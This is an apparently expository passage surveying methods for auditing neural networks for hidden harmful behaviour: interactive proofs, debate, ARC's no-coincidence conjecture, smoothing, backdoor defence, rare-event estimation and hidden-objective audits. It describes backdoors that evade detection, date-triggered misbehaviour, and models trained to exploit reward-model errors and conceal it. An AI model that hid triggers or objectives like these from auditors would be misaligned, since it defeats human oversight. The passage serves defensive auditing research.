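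For self-proving models, soundness must hold against every prover, while a model's success at convincing the verifier is measured over a distribution of inputs (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). A self-proving model may therefore fail to prove some of its answers, but no model can get a wrong answer accepted, except with the proof's small error probability.

This gives an auditor an easier alternative to certifying the network. If the developer releases only answers that the verifier accepts, the system as a whole is protected from wrong answers on every input, even if the weights contain a backdoor. However, the system sometimes gives no answer.

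The method needs a precise definition of a correct answer and a way to prove correctness, which exist for arithmetic but not for harmless advice. It also assumes that the verifier carries out its checks properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that most work in this area makes this assumption, which is harder to justify when the verifier is a person.

Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, so nobody has to design the proof system by hand, but training a verifier against some provers does not by itself guarantee it will resist others. The paper notes that proofs based on a model's internal workings can give stronger guarantees but do not yet scale to the problems it studies.

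Interactive proofs can also help with the earlier claims about probes. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, in which an untrusted prover helps a verifier find a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in a class C. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) constructs such protocols for several classes of Boolean functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* describes the aim as letting the verifier use fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn alone.

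A company could then help an auditor establish that no probe in C reads a concept well, because a high error for the resulting classifier limits how well any probe in C can do, just as it does with an agnostic learner. The company still has to do the learning, so the protocol does not make a hard class easier to learn.

### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge claims too complex for a person to check. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human judges the end of the argument. In a dispute over a large change to a program, one model might say that a function returns a wrong value, and the other might trace the function step by step. They narrow the disagreement to something the judge can look up, such as which version of a library is installed.

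Unlike the general method behind IP = PSPACE, debate works for computations with an oracle, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to a single question that the judge can answer. But Chen and colleagues object that debate requires the debaters to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful.

In a debate, an opponent with unlimited computing time could refute a false claim that no input triggers behaviour B by naming one input that does. A real model would have to find that input first. No efficient search is expected to find it in the planted networks described earlier, so the debater making the false claim would win.

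Longer arguments have a similar weakness, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with a 1,000-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the argument fails somewhere but can only challenge a step at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up unplanned in experiments.

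*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.

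In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9 per cent. The prover cannot identify the wrong step either, so it cannot point to a probability that is clearly wrong, and the estimator wins on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator, without using much more computation than the prover, can always find probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth.

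The new rules make it harder to defend some correct arguments. If all 1,000 steps are true and the estimator again gives 99.9 per cent for each, every probability is too low by only 0.1 points, which is hardly worth challenging. Yet together these small errors cast serious doubt on the conclusion. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

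Certificates of absence fit these conditions poorly. A proof that divides the inputs into a million regions and shows that each is free of B seems unstable, because a one-in-a-million doubt about each region is enough to make it plausible that B occurs in at least one of them.

The main theorems also concern claims that have a short proof if true and a short disproof if false. A false absence claim always has a short disproof, namely a bad input, but some true absence claims have no short certificate unless NP = coNP. Debate may help people check a certificate that appeals to human judgement, but only if one already exists.

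### Explanations for outrageous coincidences

If a network lacks a behaviour that almost every similar network shows, must there be a reason? The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11 per cent of the decimal digits of π were threes, for example, there should be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

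The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate, and so the whole circuit, maps different inputs to different outputs. A circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept
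- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Property P is extraordinarily unlikely to arise by chance. If the last n input bits are zeros, the other 2n bits are free, so there are 2^(2n) inputs to consider. If C behaves like a random permutation, each of them gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). The probability that none does is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ exp(−2^n).

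For n = 10, there are about a million inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit. We expect about 1,024 hits, and the probability of none is about 10^−445.

Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. Because such circuits exist, the true share of circuits with the property is larger than exp(−2^n). The conjecture implies that every other circuit with the property also has some feature that can be identified with short advice.

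The table compares this verifier with one that checks the witnesses of Feige, Kim and Ofek.

| | Refutation witness | No-coincidence advice |
|---|---|---|
| Absence claim | no assignment satisfies the formula | no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros |
| Is it true for random instances? | almost always | almost never |
| If the claim is true | some witness works for most random formulas | some advice works for every circuit |
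| If the claim is false | the verifier never accepts | it may accept about 1% of random circuits |

Accepted advice does not certify that a property is absent, because the conjecture allows false claims to be accepted as long as no true claim fails. Refutation, by contrast, never accepts a false claim, though it may fail on some true ones.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which false acceptances seem unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible structure. Only n free bits affect whether the output ends in n zeros, so we expect about one setting of those bits to produce such an output, and the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The verifier must accept the 37 per cent of these circuits that have property P. Nothing visible distinguishes them from the rest, so it will presumably accept the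 others too, on advice that shows only why P would be unsurprising.

An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. It turned out to be too easy, because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Sampling does not help with property P for large n, because hits may be far too rare to find by chance.

### How close this comes to NP = coNP

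Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. Given any circuit D with n inputs, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. It flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and changes nothing if D(x) = 1. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

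If the conjecture covered all circuits without property P, instead of 99 per cent of random circuits, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. ARC's researchers agree, but they think the missing 1 per cent makes a large difference. A verifier has to decide whether P holds to be right about every circuit, but it only has to recognize that a circuit looks random to be right about 99 per cent of random ones. For example, it could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates, because hardly any random circuits have one.

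The gap may be narrower than it looks, because a March 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows how to reduce the error under an additional assumption. Each round translates the claim "the verifier wrongly accepts this circuit" into a new circuit and runs the verifier on that too. The assumption is that each round exposes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. If that fraction is 10 per cent, 88 rounds reduce the error from 1 per cent to one in a million.

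However, the circuit grows quickly: if each translation squares its length, 88 rounds raise the length to the power 2^88. ARC members replied that they saw no clear reason to believe the assumption, and that a verifier whose running time rises this steeply as the error shrinks seemed plausible anyway. A much slower rise would be a problem for the conjecture. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so one could reduce the error rate until the verifier made no errors on any of them, and the existence of such a verifier would imply NP = coNP.

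The conjecture is unlikely to be proved or disproved soon. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so disproving it would also prove that NP differs from coNP. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms may not be enough to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

### A version for neural networks

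*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) replaces the circuits with random networks. The same arithmetic applies only if a network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent, which depends on the activation function. With ReLU and suitably scaled weights, the correlation between two signals rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. It approaches 1 as depth increases, so a deep ReLU network responds to all inputs in much the same way.

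Dunbar and Aaronson show that for very wide networks, the correlation approaches 0 exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 over a standard normal distribution. The function tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU shifted down by 1/√(2π).

Their conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth of order log n. The rare property is that no input of +1s and −1s produces an all-negative output. The rest of the conjecture is unchanged, with advice existing for every network that has the property and for at most 1 per cent of random networks.

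The printed numbers are inconsistent. There are 2^n inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(−n), so we expect one such input per network. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have no such input and therefore have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of these while accepting at most 1 per cent of random networks. A natural repair is to require only the first n/2 outputs to be negative. The expected number of such inputs is then 2^(n/2), and the estimated probability that a network has none falls to exp(−2^(n/2)).

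Even then, the estimate would have weaker support than the one for circuits. The outputs of random reversible circuits are known to be independent up to an exponentially small error, but Dunbar and Aaronson establish only a polynomially small error for networks, and they suspect that a smaller one may require exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If it is false, they would expect some behaviour in real AI models to have no discoverable explanation.

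Random networks are only a starting point, because an auditor needs advice about trained ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently guesses that this advice should take the form of compression. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero learned without data from human games, so the rules of the games, the training program and a random seed completely determine its weights. Rerunning that program takes a long time, so useful advice might also include longer programs that produce the network faster. ARC concedes that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

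## Evidence that falls short of a certificate

An auditor who cannot get a certificate of absence can still make weaker claims. The first four rows of the table are based on theorems, and the last two on how well a method has worked elsewhere.

| Evidence | What the auditor can claim | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | behaviour B is rarer than a stated limit | real inputs resemble the test inputs |
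| Randomized smoothing | no small change to this one input alters the answer | the developer deploys the smoothed network |
| Backdoor defence | an input that sets off a backdoor will probably raise an alarm | the trigger is random and the network comes from a suitable class |
| Repair | the corrected answer is probably right, whatever the input | the right answers follow a known simple pattern |
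| Estimates of rare failures | the failure rate is probably near a certain number | the method's assumptions fit the network |
| Search | capable people looked for B and did not find it | they would probably have found it |

### Testing on random inputs

Suppose an auditor draws N inputs independently from some distribution and never sees B. If B occurs on a fraction p of that distribution, the chance of N clean tests is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds 3/N. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/N.

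A million tests without a failure bound the failure rate at three in a million. A service that handles a billion inputs a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day.

If B occurs on one input in 10^12, a million tests have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A network with B is almost as likely to pass as one without it, so passing is very weak evidence that B is absent. B would still occur in the service about once every three years. Lowering the upper limit on B's frequency to 10^−12 would take three trillion tests.

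The limit also applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most 1,000 times as high, so a limit of three in a million becomes three in a thousand. But auditors rarely know such a factor, and an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time, which raises the rate from 10^−12 to 1. A network that misbehaves only after a certain date can pass any number of tests before then.

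### Smoothing with noise

Randomized smoothing supports a claim about every small change to one input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, no change to the image of length less than

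σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Length here means Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. Among networks that give the label to a fraction p of the original cloud, the fraction falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the move. For that network, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it works for networks too large for a complete verifier.

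The auditor has to estimate p by sampling. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.989 with 99.9 per cent confidence. At σ = 0.5, this bound guarantees that the answer stays the same within a distance of 1.14. For an image with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, that distance covers changing one value from 0 to 1, or changing all of them by less than one of their 255 steps.

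Extra samples increase the guaranteed distance very little. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the distance is only 3.8σ, and a larger σ adds noise that obscures the image. Each new image needs its own 100,000 runs. Each guarantee also has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so an auditor who issues 10,000 of them should allow for about ten errors.

### Defending against a random trigger

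Checking small changes to known inputs does not rule out a trigger planted elsewhere. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model planted triggers as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker starts with a clean function f and draws a trigger at random from the input distribution, then replaces f with a function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the pair is the altered function with its trigger or the clean function with an ordinary input.

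If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number d of points that functions in the class can label in all 2^d ways. For linear classifiers with 1,000 inputs, d is 1,001.

A defender cannot detect an attacker who may alter 1/d of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are d equally likely points that the function class can label in every possible way, and the labels are chosen by coin flips. Flipping the label of one random point gives a set of labels with the same distribution, so the defender can only guess. If the fraction ε that the attacker may alter is well below 1/d, a defender with unlimited time succeeds with high probability.

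A defender with limited time can use a learning algorithm. Suppose the learner needs 10,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and ε is one in ten million. The defender draws 10,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and trains the learner. The chance that the attacker altered any of these labels is at most 0.1 per cent, so the learner almost certainly gets the same data it would get from f.

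Since the trigger is also random, the learner's hypothesis agrees with f on it about 99 per cent of the time and so disagrees with the altered function. The defender raises an alarm whenever the hypothesis disagrees with the function being checked. On a clean function, this causes a false alarm for about 1 per cent of inputs.

Efficient learning is therefore sufficient for efficient defence, but Christiano and colleagues show that it is not necessary. Their example is decision trees, which test one input bit at a time and give an answer at the end of each branch. A branch with k tests receives a fraction 2^(−k) of uniformly random inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, those with 17 or more tests together receive less than 0.8 per cent.

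Suppose the clean and altered trees each answer the trigger after at most 16 questions. Then they also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits they query. There are at most 32 such bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^−32 of all inputs. If ε is smaller than that, one of the two branches must be longer than 16 questions. The clean tree rarely sends a random input down a long branch, so the long branch is almost always in the altered tree. The defender can therefore raise an alarm for any input that takes 17 or more questions, without learning anything.

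Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if programs can be obfuscated in the strong sense that cryptographers expect. Large networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient defence works for every possible network. Networks produced by ordinary training might still be defensible.

### Repair without detection

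A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without learning whether there was one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In the simplest case, the right answer f(x) is the parity of certain input bits. For any two bit strings x and r, f(x) equals f(x + r) + f(r), with addition modulo 2.

Suppose a network h computes f correctly on 99 per cent of inputs, and an attacker has chosen the other 1 per cent. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r and computes h(x + r) + h(r). Both r and x + r are uniformly random, so the network gets both right at least 98 per cent of the time, even if x is a trigger. The majority answer from 15 attempts is wrong with probability below one in a billion.

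The defence works without access to the weights, even against backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, but the defender must know something about the right answers. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to tasks whose right answers are close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions with a few dominant parity patterns. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a reply to a user is harmless.

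### Estimating very small failure rates

Most claims about language models meet none of these conditions, but an auditor can still try to estimate how often B occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. In their experiments, B occurs when the model's top-ranked next token is a particular rare token. The inputs are strings of independent random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words.

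Two of their four methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution under which B is more common, then weight each input to correct for the change. Suppose B occurs exactly when three given tokens appear in three given positions, each with probability 1/1,000. The true rate is 10^−9. If the auditor raises each of these probabilities to 1/2, about one sample in eight shows B. Each such sample gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10^−9, so the expected weighted average over all samples equals the true rate of 10^−9.

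The auditor first has to find such a distribution. One method uses the network's gradients to score how much each token raises the target's rank on average, treating every position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

The remaining two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. Quadratic logit decomposition records the activations just before the output layer, splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 runs therefore yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a normal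 curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions. They ran each model 4.3 billion times on each distribution to establish the true rates, which lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each method 65,536 runs. Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition. The normal curve method did hardly better than guessing the same number every time. The random walk was the best method on the larger models.

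In an audit, importance sampling returns zero if it never finds an input that shows B, so it is most likely to fail on the behaviours that are hardest to find. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a network that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input with a given 256-bit hash, but treating the hash as random gives the probability, 2^−256.

The same example shows that a behaviour can be very improbable on random prompts but easy to trigger deliberately. Suppose a network discloses private data when the hash of the prompt equals a stored value. An estimate of 2^−256 would be right for random prompts, but whoever chose the stored value can trigger the disclosure at will.

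Estimators also differ in whether they err too low or too high. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points, but one ten times too high by only 1.4. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) make this asymmetry adjustable and find that the best method depends on how it is set.

Their own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the activations, samples from it, keeps the samples that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the samples and the ninth stage reaches the target, the estimate is 10^−9. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized roughly equally, this method beats quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer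 model. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition can do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that an auditor worried about catastrophes may prefer.

Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. An auditor does not have these, so the published accuracy may be higher than an audit would achieve.

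### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes a more general goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that estimates computed from a network's weights can always be at least as accurate as random sampling that takes the same time. An estimator given about as much time as N runs of the network must have a squared error of at most 1/N times the variance of the output. The estimator also receives advice about the network's structure, which can be at most about as long as the weights. Because advice for a single question could just state the answer, the estimates must be accurate on average over a family of random questions.

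The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term without a formal definition. The Alignment Research Center's working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs and give 100/2^n, unless the advice included a reason to expect the same output on the others.

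Structure can make rare events much easier to estimate. If B requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, a few million runs are enough to measure the three rates, and their product is 10^−18. Sampling B directly would take about 10^18 runs.

The estimate depends on the claim that the three conditions are independent, however. An attacker could build a network in which they occur together, and the estimate would then be far too low unless the advice revealed the connection. *Competing with sampling* does not require the estimator to check its advice, because a trusted program is meant to watch training and write the advice. An auditor who receives advice from a developer may not trust it. The post also considers a version with checkable advice, in which the running time grows by a factor equal to the length of the weights.

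### Progress on random networks

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported estimators that match sampling for several random problems. One of them estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF, which is much easier than refuting the formula. For a random 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, the expected fraction is (7/8)^10,000, or about 10^−580. This estimate is accurate because the true fraction is almost certainly 0. But a formula with exactly one satisfying assignment has a fraction of about 10^−301, and an estimator that only has to match sampling can treat both fractions as 0.

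*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fully connected networks with random weights. The inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network without running it.

With one hidden layer, the network's exact average output is easy to compute. A hidden neuron with weight vector w receives a normally distributed signal with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|, so its average output after ReLU is |w|/√(2π). The network's average output is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its output weight. With a second hidden layer, the signals are no longer exactly normal, so Wu and colleagues pass approximate cumulants from layer to layer. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances, and the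 higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution.

They prove that for a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small target errors, this is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, their best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. When it had eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was less efficient than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

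The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output is a small probability. Using as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, their method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same budget would give an estimate of zero about 99 per cent of the time.

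Depth remains a problem. The Alignment Research Center has sponsored a public contest for better methods. Its second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

### Progress on trained networks

Training undermines the approximation behind these results. In a wide random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important. The Alignment Research Center hopes to identify these using advice that is updated at every training step. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

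Even tiny fully trained networks have been difficult to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models, including networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Model's accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but 1 in 13,000 | far more efficient than sampling |
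| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

For the smallest model, the difference between the two output scores is a linear function in each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, the signs and sizes of a few coefficients are enough to prove that the model always answers correctly. In the other two, the coefficients of the two numbers agree to about one part in 2,048. The model can therefore be wrong only when the numbers are almost equal, and measuring that thin region of the plane gives the error rate of 1 in 13,000.

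The number of such pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach fails for the 432-parameter model. Researchers at the Center worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for a similar analysis. The researchers would consider an estimate that matched sampling on this model a major breakthrough.

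Language models are many orders of magnitude larger. Christiano (2026) notes in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random mathematics problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing the model, and he sees no hope of doing so soon. He now leads the Center and gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. For now, sampling and importance sampling are the realistic options for trained language models.

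### Searching for hidden objectives

In many audits, people look for problems with whatever tools they have. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test of this approach, in which Anthropic researchers planted a problem in a language model and asked others to find it. The researchers trained the model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these errors, including some it had only read about in training documents, and to conceal that it was doing so.

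Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. Their methods included searches of the training data, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

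The exercise used only one model, so it could not show how success varies with the behaviour or the way it was planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 56 language models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent conducts the audits, so the researchers can repeat them with different tools.

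The agent did best with tools that use other models to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. The planted behaviour was easier to find when researchers had trained the model on documents describing it than when they had trained it on examples of it, and further training the model not to confess made audits harder.

A failed search is evidence of absence only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if B were present. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a network has B. If the search finds B three times out of four when it is there, a failure reduces this to

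(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9), or about 2.7 per cent.

Three successes among four teams only weakly support that rate, though. Even if the teams were a random sample with equal access, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 19 to 99 per cent. If the rate were 19 per cent, a failed search would lower the probability only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

An auditor can measure the search's success rate more directly by planting similar behaviours in copies of the network. If the team finds all 20 independently planted behaviours, its success rate for that kind is at least 86 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and a failed search on the real network lowers the probability that B is present from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent or less. But this applies only to behaviours that are about as hard to find as the planted ones. If somebody has hidden B so well that no efficient search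 can find it, the search fails whether B is there or not, and the probability stays at 10 per cent.
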